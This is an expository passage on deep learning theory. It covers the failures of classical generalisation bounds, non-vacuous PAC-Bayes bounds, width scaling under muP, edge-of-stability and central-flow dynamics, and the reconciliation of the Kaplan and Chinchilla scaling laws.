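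The simplest version of the bound is useless for neural networks. Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR10 network has 1.6 million parameters. If a computer uses 32 bits for each, the network can represent up to about 2^53,000,000 rules, and the formula limits the gap to about 1,900 percentage points. Such a bound is called vacuous because no error rate can exceed 100%.

Statisticians had better measures than the number of rules. One, Rademacher complexity, scores a set of rules by how well they can match random labels on the training inputs. A set that can match any labels gets the highest possible score. Many theorists hoped that some such measure would show networks to be simpler than their parameter counts suggested.

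### The random-label experiments

Zhang and colleagues in effect measured this kind of complexity, and their networks scored close to the maximum. After fitting random labels perfectly, their CIFAR10 network did no better than guessing on test images, so the same network and training method could produce a gap of about 90 percentage points between training and test error. Any bound that ignores the labels must be at least that large. When the network learns the real labels, such a bound therefore guarantees only that the test error is below about 90%, when it is actually about 14%.

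*The paper that killed deep learning theory*, an online essay about these experiments, reports that the networks still reached almost zero training loss when the researchers rearranged the pixels within each image or replaced the images with pure noise. It also reports that random labels slowed training by a factor of only 1.5 to 3.5, and that a larger network learned random labels for 95.2% of the training images in ImageNet.

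Zhang and colleagues also proved that memorising takes surprisingly few parameters. A two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each. A CIFAR10 image has 3,072 numbers, so about 103,000 weights are enough for 50,000 images. The network in the experiment had 16 times as many.

The result also ruled out explanations based only on the training algorithm. Moritz Hardt, Benjamin Recht and Yoram Singer had shown that a network generalises if removing one training example would barely change it, and that training briefly with small steps produces such a network. But their guarantee does not depend on the labels either, so it cannot distinguish the network that generalised from the one that memorised. Hardt and Recht also co-wrote the random-label paper that undermined their explanation.

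This argument might not apply to bounds based on the trained weights, because a network may need larger weights to memorise random labels than to learn real ones. But when Zhang and colleagues preprocessed MNIST images for a linear classifier, its weights became larger and its test error fell, so larger weights do not always mean worse generalisation.

### The construction of Nagarajan and Kolter

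After these experiments, theorists tried to apply uniform convergence to a much smaller set of rules, only the networks that gradient descent reaches on the data in question. Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter argued in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019) that even this may not be enough. They observed that several bounds based on weights became worse as they added training data, while the test error fell. They then constructed cases in which uniform convergence provably fails.

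In the simplest case, each example consists of a signal that always indicates the correct label and a very long list of random numbers unrelated to the label. A linear classifier trained on these examples by gradient descent learns the signal, but it also stores a trace of the random numbers from every training example.

Suppose the signal adds 4 to the score for the correct label. On a training example, the stored trace adds another 32. On a new example, the random numbers match no trace in the classifier, so they add almost nothing. The score stays close to 4 and the answer is right. Reversing the sign of every random number in the training examples, while leaving the signals and labels alone, changes the trace's contribution to −32. The total is then −28, and the classifier gets every altered example wrong.

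The altered dataset is as likely as the original, because the random numbers are equally likely to be positive or negative. So for almost any dataset we might draw, gradient descent could have reached the classifier trained on the altered version, which is nearly perfect on new data but wrong on every example in the original. A bound that covers every classifier gradient descent might reach has to cover this one too, so it cannot guarantee a gap much smaller than 100 percentage points.

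Nagarajan and Kolter produced a similar failure in a wide neural network trained to distinguish points on two spheres of slightly different sizes. These examples are constructed, so the "may be unable" in their paper's title is appropriately cautious. In 2020 Jeffrey Negrea, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy defended uniform convergence by applying it to a simpler stand-in for the trained network and bounding the difference between the two. In the linear example, the natural stand-in is the same classifier without the stored random numbers.

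### Bounds that are not vacuous

Other theorists stopped giving every rule the same guarantee. In a PAC-Bayes bound, they spread a budget of prior plausibility over the possible rules before seeing the data, and the guarantee is stronger for rules that received more of it. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) One natural choice is to favour rules with short descriptions. If someone can write down the trained network in a certain number of bits, using a code chosen in advance, then with probability 1 − δ:

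test error ≤ training error + √[(bits × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) ÷ (2 × number of examples)]

With 50,000 examples and a δ of 1%, a network that fits into 1,000 bits has a test error at most 8.4 percentage points above its training error. The formula also distinguishes between the two networks of Zhang and colleagues. A list of 50,000 random labels from ten categories contains about 166,000 bits, and no code can shorten it much. A network that has memorised the list needs a description of at least roughly that length, so the formula allows a gap of over 100 percentage points. A network trained on real labels may have a much shorter description, because real labels follow patterns.

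Dziugaite and Roy calculated the first well-known bound of this family for an overparameterised network in 2017. On a two-category version of MNIST, they guaranteed an error below about 16%, when the measured error was about 3%. The guarantee applied to a version of the network with random noise in its weights, not to the original. For random labels, the same calculation gave a vacuous bound, as it should. In 2019 Wenda Zhou and colleagues compressed an ImageNet classifier and guaranteed an error below 97%, which is only slightly better than the 99.9% expected from guessing among a thousand categories.

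Sanae Lotfi, Marc Finzi and colleagues extended the method to language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023). They trained models with up to nearly a billion parameters in a restricted form that compresses extremely well, and found that larger models had better bounds. But the restricted models wrote poor text. A year later, Lotfi and colleagues counted individual tokens (words or parts of words) as examples instead of whole documents. This gave them so many more examples that they could use milder compression, and they obtained bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion parameters and writes good text. The newer guarantee is narrower in one respect, because it covers fresh next words only in contexts that appeared in training.

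*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) uses bounds of this kind, which are among the more successful, to argue that the gap between training and test loss should shrink as language models and their training sets grow together. Kolter co-wrote this paper and also contributed to the best-known case against uniform convergence.

### Wilson's defence of the older theory

Andrew Gordon Wilson, who worked on the language-model bounds, argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that the supposed mysteries were never specific to neural networks. Other models can fit random labels and still generalise from real ones, and double descent occurs in linear models. In his view, theorists could already explain all this with PAC-Bayes and description-length bounds, whose foundations are decades old.

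Wilson's central idea is a soft inductive bias. To avoid overfitting, a statistician might allow only straight lines and simple curves. Wilson would allow polynomials with very high powers but penalise each power more than the last. If the penalty doubles each time, it is 1,024 times as large for the tenth power as for the constant term. Such a model can fit random points, but it produces a simple curve whenever one fits the data. The size of the set of possible rules then matters much less than which rules the penalty favours.

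Wilson is right that the random-label experiments refuted bounds based on everything a network could represent, but not every older theory. However, a description-length bound applies to an already trained and compressed network. It guarantees that a network with a short description and low training error will work on new data, but it does not explain why gradient descent finds a network with a short description. Wilson argues that larger networks are more strongly biased towards compressible solutions, and the language-model results support him. Researchers still cannot derive the strength of this bias from the architecture and the training algorithm. Wilson also accepts that some features of deep learning are more distinctive, including how well networks learn their own representations.

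Simon and colleagues responded to the failure of classical bounds by trying to predict accurately what networks typically do, instead of seeking guarantees that hold in the worst case. Such predictions would usually be more useful to an engineer choosing between two networks. A regulator who needs assurance about a system's error rate might still prefer a guarantee, although a large test set usually provides a tighter one with much less mathematics.

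### What the failures cost

The mistake about internal covariate shift did engineers little harm, because batch normalisation worked whatever the reason and they could go on using it. It mainly misled anyone who tried to design better methods by stabilising layer inputs. Three years after the original paper, one group refuted the explanation by interfering with the supposed cause. Other researchers can use the same approach to test the explanation given for any technique. The variants that trained just as well also showed that designers had more freedom than they had thought.

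The information bottleneck took more work to test because it made several linked claims about networks in general. Saxe and colleagues had to separate compression from the activation function, from generalisation and from randomness, and nine years after the original paper researchers are still arguing about how to measure compression. They did learn that measured information in a deterministic network partly reflects the measuring method. This finding also applies well outside this theory, so anyone who uses mutual information to study a network now has to justify their choice of bins or noise.

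The failure of classical generalisation bounds was probably the biggest setback for theorists, who had worked on the bounds for decades, but they also learned the most from it. With one fairly simple experiment, Zhang and colleagues ruled out a whole class of explanations, including some that nobody had yet proposed. They could do this because the bounds made exact claims about every network in a set, so a single memorising network was enough to show how weak those claims had to be. The information bottleneck was also broad, but its central quantity changed with the choice of bins, so its defenders could dispute every negative result.

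## General theories that yield working rules: width scaling and the edge of stability

Generalisation bounds limit how badly a network can do, but engineers can't use them to choose a learning rate. Two other general theories do give numbers for training runs. One grew out of mathematics about infinitely wide networks and led to a rule for setting learning rates. The other began with the observation that gradient descent kept working at learning rates where textbook theory predicted it would diverge.

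### Infinite width and the neural tangent kernel

A layer's width, n, is the number of units in it. Each unit in the next layer multiplies the layer's n outputs by n weights and adds up the results. If the weights start at random with a typical size of 1, positive and negative terms partly cancel, and the typical size of the sum grows like √n, from about 10 for 100 units to about 100 for 10,000. Starting weights therefore have to shrink like 1/√n to keep the sums about the same size as width grows, a rule that LeCun and colleagues published in 1998.

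With this starting size, the wider the network is, the less each hidden unit has to change during training. Suppose the last hidden layer has 10,000 units, so each output weight is about 0.01, and training has to change the output by 1. It is enough for every unit to change by 0.01 in the helpful direction, since 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. With a million units, the weights are about 0.001 and each unit has to change by only 0.001. As the width approaches infinity, the change in each unit approaches zero, yet the network still learns to give the right output.

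In 2018 Arthur Jacot and colleagues worked out how training behaves in this limit. The prediction for any input becomes a linear function of the parameters:

prediction = starting prediction + sum over parameters of (starting gradient × change in parameter)

At the beginning of training, an input's gradient for a parameter is how fast the prediction for that input rises as the parameter increases. These starting gradients act as fixed features, and training only sets the weight on each one. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures the similarity of two inputs by multiplying their gradients, parameter by parameter, and adding up the products. The sum is how strongly training on one input moves the prediction for the other.

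Fixed features let theorists use what they already knew about linear regression to predict a linearised network's average test error on a given task. They found double descent in linearised networks too. But Simon and colleagues point out that these models often overestimate how much data a real network needs. The NTK limit, the extreme case of lazy training, simplifies training a network to fitting a linear model. There is some evidence that fine-tuning a language model comes close to this linear behaviour, but the limit is a poor model of training from scratch.

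### A limit in which features change

In 2018, several groups found a different infinite-width limit by shrinking the output weights like 1/n instead of 1/√n. With 10,000 units, each output weight is about 0.0001, so each unit has to change by 1 to change the output by 1. The same is true with a million units, so the features keep changing however wide the network becomes. Theorists call this a mean-field limit because they follow the distribution of all the units instead of each unit separately, much as physicists replace the pull of many particles with an average field.

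At first the mean-field results covered only networks with one hidden layer. Mario Geiger and colleagues extended the idea to deeper networks in 2020, as did Greg Yang and Edward Hu in 2021 as part of Tensor Programs, a series of papers on the mathematics of very wide networks. Yang and Hu wrote each setting, such as a layer's learning rate, as a constant times a power of the width, then looked for powers that neither stop training nor make it blow up as the width goes to infinity. Simon and colleagues call it remarkable that every acceptable choice leads to one of two kinds of limit, one with frozen features and one with features that evolve. The maximal update parameterisation (muP) lets every layer change as much as it can without blowing up.

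### Why the learning rate must shrink with width

The most useful part of muP follows from a short argument about one hidden unit. Adam, the adaptive optimiser used for most language models, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, regardless of the gradient's size.

Before training, a unit's weights have nothing to do with its inputs, which is why the terms in its sum partly cancel. An update is different. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the input that the weight multiplies, so if the sum needs to rise, training raises the weights on positive inputs and lowers the weights on negative ones. Every change pushes the sum the same way and nothing cancels. For inputs with a typical size of 1:

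change in the unit's sum ≈ n × learning rate

With a width of 256 and a learning rate of 0.001, one step changes the sum by about 0.256. At a width of 4,096, the same learning rate changes it by about 4.1, several times the sum's original size. Dividing the learning rate by 16, the ratio of the widths, gives 0.0000625 and brings the change back to 0.256. Under Adam, the learning rate for hidden layers must therefore be proportional to 1/n.

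Other layers need different treatment. A unit in the first layer adds up the network's inputs, such as the pixels of an image, and their number doesn't grow with the width. An engineer who widens a network from 256 to 4,096 should make these changes:

| Weights | Starting size, usual practice | Starting size, muP | Adam learning rate, usual practice | Adam learning rate, muP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
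| Input | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Hidden | Divide by 4 | Divide by 4 | Same | Divide by 16 |
| Output | Divide by 4 | Divide by 16 | Same | Divide by 16 |

The rule depends on the optimiser. In plain stochastic gradient descent under muP, the gradients of the hidden weights already shrink with width, so the hidden learning rate stays the same. The input layer's learning rate has to rise 16-fold, and the output layer's has to fall 16-fold.

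The same reasoning changes a formula inside transformers. To compute how relevant one word is to another, a transformer multiplies two lists of d numbers, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The total is usually divided by √d, which is right if the lists are unrelated, but training makes them related, so muP divides by d instead.

Dividing a single learning rate by 16 for the whole network would stop the hidden layers from becoming unstable, but the input layer, which in a language model stores a list of numbers for each word, would then learn 16 times too slowly. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained transformers up to a width of 8,192 and found that the widest did worse with its best single learning rate than with muP.

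### Tuning a small model to train a large one

Engineers normally find a good learning rate by trying several, which they can't do with a model they can afford to train only once. If the best settings don't change with width, they can search on a narrow model and copy the result to the wide one. When Yang and colleagues trained a simple image classifier on CIFAR-10 in the usual way, the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten between widths of 256 and 8,192. Under muP, the best rate at a width of 128 was also the best at 8,192.

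They then tried the method on larger language and translation models:

| Large model | Its parameters | Small model used for tuning | Cost of tuning | Result with muP | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German translator | 211 million | 15 million | Three trials on the large model | Median translation score 26.34 | 26.40 with the software's default settings |
| BERT-large | 350 million | 13 million | One full training run | Test loss 1.683 | 1.731 with published settings |
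| GPT-3, 6.7 billion version | 6.7 billion | 40 million | 7% of a full training run | Validation loss 1.98 | 2.03 with published settings |

For the translator and BERT-large, they also copied settings from the small model without muP, and training diverged.

The GPT-3 experiment widened the model from 256 to 4,096, and the resulting model did about as well on a range of tests as the published version with twice as many parameters. However, some of the difference in loss between the muP model and the comparison model may come from two other differences in how they were set up. Yang and colleagues used 32-bit arithmetic for the muP model because it kept diverging with 16-bit arithmetic, which the comparison model used. They also discovered afterwards that they had given the comparison model a different way of representing word positions.

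A smaller German–English translation experiment is more convincing because Yang and colleagues repeated the whole search 25 times. With the same amount of computation, they could test five combinations of settings on the full model, or use muP and test 64 on a model a quarter as wide. The median score was 35.33 for searches on the narrow model and 35.00 for searches on the full one. Using the narrow model improved reliability more than it improved the median. A quarter of its searches ended at 35.27 or below, compared with 33.62 or below for the full model.

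Yang and colleagues did not expect settings for weight decay and other forms of regularisation to transfer, because these depend on the amount of data as well as the size of the model. They found in experiments that settings also transferred between different batch sizes and lengths of training, but they had no derivation for this.

### Extending the rule to depth

Yang and colleagues also copied settings from shallow transformers to deeper ones, again without a theory. This mostly worked, but the best scale for the initial weights did not transfer well. Theorists have since looked for a rule for how settings should change with depth.

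In most modern deep networks, each layer adds its output to a running total. If 100 layers each add a random +1 or −1, the total is typically about 10 away from zero, but if they all add +1, it is 100. To keep the total from growing with depth, one can divide each contribution by the square root of the depth if the contributions are random, or by the depth itself if they are aligned.

According to Simon and colleagues, both choices give a stable limit as the depth approaches infinity. With the square root, the running total wanders from layer to layer like a diffusing particle, while with the full division it changes smoothly. Dey and colleagues found in 2025 that realistic transformers reach qualitatively different solutions in the two limits. Work published in 2026 continues to develop the smooth version, but Simon and colleagues think it is not yet clear which limit is more important.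 Theorists could reject one of the two width limits because its features never change, but they have no equally simple reason to reject either depth limit.

### What the infinite-width theory leaves unexplained

Yang and colleagues found by experiment that transformers generally needed a width of at least about 256 units, along with a minimum depth, batch size and training length, for their settings to transfer well. A theorem about infinitely wide networks does not guarantee that this width is enough.

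They also pointed out that the theory of the infinite-width limit does not explain why the best learning rate settles at a much smaller width than the loss does. Transfer is useful only because of this difference. The small model has to be wide enough for its best learning rate to be near the infinite-width value, but if its predictions had settled too, it would be as good as the large model, and nobody would need to train the large one. Simon and colleagues cite later work suggesting that a few statistics of the network settle quickly as width grows and approximately determine the best settings.

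Simon and colleagues also identify a broader belief behind this research, which they call the Discretization Hypothesis. Many theorists think of a practical network as a noisy, finite approximation to an infinite one, much as a weather model approximates continuous air with a grid of points. If so, finite size should save money but generally make performance worse. In one experiment that fits this view, Yang and colleagues trained transformers with widths from 256 to 32,768 using the same settings, and the wider ones matched or beat the narrower ones at almost every point in training. Simon and colleagues say the hypothesis would be refuted by a general benefit of finite size that researchers could not get in any other way.

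### When gradient descent should diverge

The NTK limit implies that the curvature of the loss hardly changes during training. In real networks it can change a great deal, and experiments on this change led to the second theory, the edge of stability.

The simplest loss with curvature is a bowl, ½ × S × x², where x is the distance from the bottom and S is the sharpness. Gradient descent follows the same rule here as it did for the error in the fruit shop, where S was 10:

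new x = (1 − learning rate × S) × old x

With a learning rate of 0.02, everything depends on whether S is above or below 100:

| Sharpness | Multiplier per step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | Reaches the bottom in one step |
| 99 | −0.98 | Jumps from side to side, shrinking by 2% a step |
| 100 | −1 | Jumps between the same two points for ever |
| 101 | −1.02 | Jumps from side to side, growing by 2% a step |

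If the distance grows by 2% each step, it reaches about 7 times its starting value after 100 steps and about 400 million times after 1,000. In general, gradient descent diverges when the sharpness exceeds 2 ÷ learning rate. A bowl in many dimensions has a different curvature in each main direction, and gradient descent diverges if the curvature in even one of them exceeds this threshold.

A network's loss is shaped roughly like a bowl within any small region, so textbook analyses assumed that successful training stays where the sharpness is below the threshold. A popular rule of thumb, from LeCun and others in the 1990s, was to set the learning rate to 1 ÷ sharpness.

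### The edge of stability

In the full-dataset experiments that weakened the smoothness account of batch normalisation, the sharpness instead rose to the threshold and stayed at or just above it. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues ran these experiments for *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* and called the rise progressive sharpening. When the sharpness crossed the threshold, the weights began to swing more and more widely, as in the bowl, and the loss jumped. But training did not diverge. The loss often rose from one step to the next, but it kept falling over long periods.

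They saw this in fully connected and convolutional networks with several activation functions, in a transformer and in deep linear networks. In 2018 Lei Wu and colleagues had already noticed that gradient descent finished at a sharpness close to 2 divided by the learning rate. In 2020 Stanisław Jastrzębski and colleagues had in effect conjectured the whole pattern, but they had not trained on the full dataset.

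Staying below the threshold would have required far more training steps. When experimenters trained a VGG image classifier on CIFAR-10 with extremely small steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To keep the sharpness below the threshold throughout, the learning rate would have had to be less than 0.0009, and training would have taken at least 16,622 steps. With a learning rate of 0.16, whose threshold is only 12.5, training took 329 steps.

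Two further experiments suggested that the match with the threshold was unlikely to be a coincidence. In one, the experimenters trained a network at a learning rate of 0.01 until its sharpness levelled off near 200, then cut the rate by a third, which raised the threshold to 300. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and levelled off at the new threshold. In the other, they added momentum, which makes each step continue part of the previous one. For a bowl, the threshold with ordinary momentum is (2 + 2 × momentum) ÷ learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.01 and a momentum of 0.9, this is 380, compared with 200 without momentum. When networks were trained with various amounts of momentum, their sharpness levelled off at the values given by the formula.

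Constantly resetting the learning rate to 1 ÷ current sharpness, as the old rule of thumb suggests, worked clearly worse than fixing it at 1 ÷ starting sharpness, even though the fixed rate often made the loss go up. The results also contradict an assumption that some mathematical proofs rely on, that gradient descent lowers the loss at every step, at least for the learning rates people would want to use.

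### How the swings reduce the sharpness

Approximating the loss as a quadratic bowl explains why the weights start to oscillate, but not why the oscillations stop growing. *Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) explains why they stop by adding the cubic term, which describes how the curvature changes from place to place.

A loss with two parameters, ½ × z × x², shows how this works. It is a valley whose floor is at x = 0 and whose curvature across the floor is z. If z is 101 and the learning rate is 0.02, each step flips the sign of x and increases its size by 2%. The gradient for z is ½ × x², which is positive on both sides of the valley, so each step also lowers z by 0.02 × ½ × x². When x is 0.1, z falls by only 0.0001. When x is 10, z falls by 1 in a single step, enough to lower it from 101 to 100, where x stops growing. The swings across the valley therefore move the weights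 along it, towards the part where it is wider.

In a real network, the rest of training keeps pushing the sharpness up. Damian and colleagues combined the two effects in a pair of equations, where the excess is the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2 ÷ learning rate:

new swing = −(1 + learning rate × excess) × old swing

new excess = old excess + learning rate × (a − b × swing² ÷ 2)

Here a is the strength of progressive sharpening and b is the strength of the opposing effect. The resulting cycle has four stages:

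1. The sharpness rises past the threshold.
2. The swings grow.
3. Large swings drive the sharpness back below the threshold.
4. The swings shrink, and the sharpness starts to rise again.

After a change of variables, these dynamics become the standard predator-prey model, with the oscillations as predators and the excess sharpness as prey. The oscillations grow when there is excess sharpness, and the larger oscillations then remove the excess.

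The theory predicts that gradient descent behaves almost as if it were minimising the loss under the constraint that sharpness stays at or below 2 ÷ learning rate. Damian and colleagues proved this for a limited number of steps under stated conditions. They also tracked two small image classifiers and a small transformer during training, and the equations closely predicted the loss, the sharpness and the distance from the constrained path.

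This also suggests why warm-up helps. Each small increase in the learning rate lowers the threshold slightly, and small swings can bring the sharpness down to it. A sudden large increase may make the weights diverge before the sharpness can fall.

The proof covers only the case where one direction is above the threshold. Networks usually reach a stage where several are, and the oscillations along these directions interact in complicated and often chaotic ways. Damian and colleagues also assumed progressive sharpening without explaining it.

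### Central flows

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, avoided the chaos by predicting only the average path. The swings to the two sides cancel in the average, but their push towards lower sharpness does not, because it depends on the square of the swing. With one swinging direction, the average path follows:

rate of change of weights = −learning rate × (gradient of loss + ½ × average squared swing × gradient of sharpness)

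Using this equation requires knowing the average squared swing. Cohen and colleagues argued that only one value can be right, because smaller swings would let the sharpness rise above the threshold and larger ones would push it below. The value that keeps the sharpness at the threshold is 2a/b, in the notation of the earlier equations. The same reasoning works when several directions swing at once, although the right values are then harder to calculate.

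They call the resulting smooth path a central flow. They tested it on six kinds of network, including convolutional networks, transformers and the newer Mamba design, using a subset of CIFAR-10 and an artificial sorting task. The flow generally stayed close to real training when both started from the same weights, while the usual smooth approximation, which ignores the swings, drifted away once training reached the edge of stability. In one run where the weights swung along three directions, the flow accurately predicted the average size of the swings in each, although the individual swings looked erratic.

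The central flow also explains why the training loss can make the network's progress look worse than it is. The weights bounce between the valley walls, which raises the measured loss above the loss on the valley floor by about the average squared swing divided by the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.02 and swings of about 0.01, the difference is 0.0001 ÷ 0.02 = 0.005. Cohen and colleagues proved that the loss along the central flow never rises. This loss is similar to the one engineers see after they lower the learning rate at the end of training.

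RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, divides each parameter's step by the recent size of that parameter's gradients. At high learning rates, doubling the learning rate makes the swings bigger, which roughly doubles the gradients, so the actual steps stay about the same size. The learning rate still matters because it controls how strongly the swings push training towards lower curvature, where the optimiser can take larger steps. When Cohen and colleagues removed this push from the flow, the simulated training moved into sharper regions, took smaller steps and made slower progress.

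### Where the predictions fail

Central flows become less accurate as the learning rate rises and after very large jumps in the loss. They are also less accurate for networks with components that aren't smooth, such as ReLU, a serious limitation because ReLU is so common. They tend to be less accurate with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, than with squared error. Simulating them takes so much computation that Cohen and colleagues could use only small networks and datasets. They derived the flows informally and supported the derivation with experiments.

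Several papers have since worked on these gaps. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the central flow more systematically, gives results on when gradient descent converges to it, and covers the case of several swinging directions, which Damian and colleagues had left open. *Rod Flow* (2026) and *Edge Flow* (2026) propose rival models that track the size of the swings. A central flow holds the sharpness exactly at the threshold, so it misses the initial overshoot and settling that *Edge Flow* reproduces. According to *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026), averaging rod flow over the cycle of rising and falling swings gives the central flow. The paper also derives central flows for momentum, which Cohen and colleagues' theory did not cover.

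Progressive sharpening still lacks a full explanation, but *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) narrows down when it happens. Sharpness rises only if it starts below the level at which it would stabilise and the effective learning rate leaves it room to grow.

A larger gap is that engineers almost never train on the full dataset at every step. With random batches, the sharpness is lower when the batches are smaller or the learning rate is higher, but it doesn't always settle at a fixed value. Nobody has a formula as simple as 2 ÷ learning rate to predict where it will go. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026) reports the first evidence of progressive sharpening in large-scale language-model training, from saved versions of the open model OLMo-2. But rising sharpness alone does not show that such a model reaches the edge of stability. In October 2026, researchers were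 still investigating whether these models do, in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026).

### Why the results transfer, and whether simpler reasoning would do

Both theories concern quantities that every network has, such as width, learning rate and curvature, and need very little information about the task. Cohen and colleagues' derivation doesn't use the fact that the loss comes from a neural network, so they expect it to apply to designs that nobody has invented yet. This generality also limits their conclusions. They can show that a higher learning rate acts like a penalty on sharpness, but not how that penalty affects what the network learns.

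The theories also gave numerical predictions that anyone could have tested in an afternoon by training a small network. They would have been wrong if the best learning rate for the hidden layers had not followed 1/n, or if the sharpness had levelled off at 3 ÷ learning rate.

The 1/n rule for hidden layers follows from the much simpler argument about one unit, which doesn't require infinite limits. Trial and error would probably not have led to the rest of muP. An engineer could plot the best learning rate at several widths and extrapolate, but would still use one rate for every layer, the compromise that limited the performance of the widest transformer. The theory showed which layers need different rates and ruled out the scalings that freeze the features. Common software still used the old scaling by default in 2022, although the simple argument had been available for decades.

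The simple bowl model gives the correct threshold for the edge of stability, 2 ÷ learning rate, but an engineer who kept the VGG network below it would have needed about 50 times as many steps. One who knew no theory and just raised the learning rate until training failed would have done much better. The theory has not yet produced a design rule as definite as dividing by 16. It has mainly given researchers a quantity to measure in any network, thresholds they can calculate for other optimisers, and a reason to distrust proofs in which the loss falls at every step.

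## Prediction without explanation: scaling laws

The theory behind muP helps engineers choose settings for a large model, but not forecast how good the model will be. For that they use scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's test loss to its size, its training data and the computation used in training. Scaling laws are empirical. Researchers fit a curve to past training runs and extend it to the next one. A theory would also explain why the curve has that shape. Boyle's law had no such explanation until physicists developed the kinetic theory of gases, and Simon and colleagues note that many other physical laws, including Kepler's and Ohm's, also began as empirical laws.

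### The formula and its constants

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 1.92 corresponds to a typical p of about 15%. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula to the losses of many language models:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

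N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from finite data. The exponents a and b control how fast these terms shrink, so doubling N divides the second term by 2^a. All five constants come from the fit. The formula can't produce a peak like the one in double descent, but such peaks are rare in large-scale studies.

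Hoffmann and colleagues' best-known model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, list the original constants and a later re-estimate by Besiroglu and colleagues, who reported minor errors in the original fitting. For Chinchilla they give:

| | Original constants | Re-estimate |
|---|---|---|
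| E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A and a | 406.4 and 0.3392 | 482.0 and 0.3478 |
| B and b | 410.7 and 0.2849 | 2,085.43 and 0.3658 |
| Extra loss from finite size | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Extra loss from finite data | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 1.92 | 1.97 |

The two predictions are within 3% of each other, although B differs by a factor of five, because a larger B combined with a larger b produces much the same curve over the range of the experiments. But the original constants imply that further scaling could reduce Chinchilla's loss by up to 0.23, while the re-estimated ones imply only 0.16. An engineer can rely on the formula near the data but can learn little from its constants about what limits a model.

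### Why the 2020 and 2022 laws disagreed

Jared Kaplan and colleagues published influential scaling laws for language models in 2020. They and Hoffmann's group agreed that loss falls predictably with scale, but gave conflicting advice about how to divide additional compute between model size and training data. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so for a fixed amount of compute, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best N grows as compute^0.73, while Hoffmann and colleagues found compute^0.50.

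With 100 times as much compute, a developer who followed the 2020 law would make the model 29 times as large and train it on 3.5 times as many tokens, while one who followed the 2022 law would increase both model size and tokens tenfold. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. Chinchilla trained on 20 tokens per parameter and outperformed a DeepMind model four times its size that had used about as much compute.

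Pearce and Song traced much of the disagreement to how the two groups counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embedding layer, which stores a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. By Pearce and Song's formula, a model with 1 billion other parameters has about 47 million in this layer, so leaving them out barely changes the total. A model with 1 million other parameters has about 4.7 million in this layer, so most of its parameters go uncounted. Without the embedding layer, the larger model appears to be 1,000 times the size of the smaller one, but it is really about 180 times the size.

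To check this, Pearce and Song used Hoffmann's formula to simulate models in the size range that Kaplan and colleagues had studied, leaving out the embedding parameters. The exponent was 0.74 with the original constants and 0.78 with the re-estimated ones. They then trained five tiny models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. They also showed algebraically that, in Kaplan's units, the relationship only resembles a power law, and only over a limited range, which is why the 2020 advice failed for much larger models.

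Tomer Porian and colleagues, also in 2024, reproduced the 2020 law and identified three causes of its difference from Hoffmann and colleagues' law: the omitted computation in the network's last layer, the length of warm-up, and optimiser settings that needed retuning for each model size. A warm-up of fixed length takes up much of a small model's short training run. Small models therefore seemed to need more data than they did, so the best amount of data appeared to grow more slowly with compute than it does. Both teams rejected Hoffmann and colleagues' suggestion that the difference came from how the learning rate fell during training. In Pearce and Song's test, adopting Hoffmann's schedule moved the exponent slightly the wrong way, from 0.46 to 0.49.

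These explanations are narrow, since they cover one disagreement between two sets of experiments and do not explain why loss follows a power law. They are also testable, and they are worth a great deal of money because the exponent determines how a developer divides the budget for a training run. Biderman and colleagues add that labs use loss forecasts to notice early when an expensive run is going wrong.

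Forecasts can still fail if the small experiments are too alike. If a developer always uses 20 tokens per parameter, N and D rise together, both extra terms shrink together, and the developer cannot tell from the runs how much of the loss comes from each term. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) tested such fits on runs at other ratios. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction, Hoffmann's formula averaged 0.78 and Kaplan's 0.50. *Skaling* (2026) combines the two formulas. On one large collection of runs, the combined formula's error in predicting larger models was about a third of that of Hoffmann's, but the two did about equally well on the most distant predictions.

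### Theories of the exponents

Theorists have several explanations for why loss follows a power law, and each ties the exponent to another quantity that researchers could in principle measure.

Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan attributed the exponent to the dimension of the data. Suppose the data lie on a surface with d dimensions, and a network with N parameters can divide it into about N patches. Making the patches half as wide takes 2^d times as many. If the network fits a straight piece to each patch, its error is proportional to the square of the patch width, and its squared error to the fourth power. The loss above the floor is then proportional to 1/N^(4/d). An exponent of 0.34 would imply about 12 dimensions.

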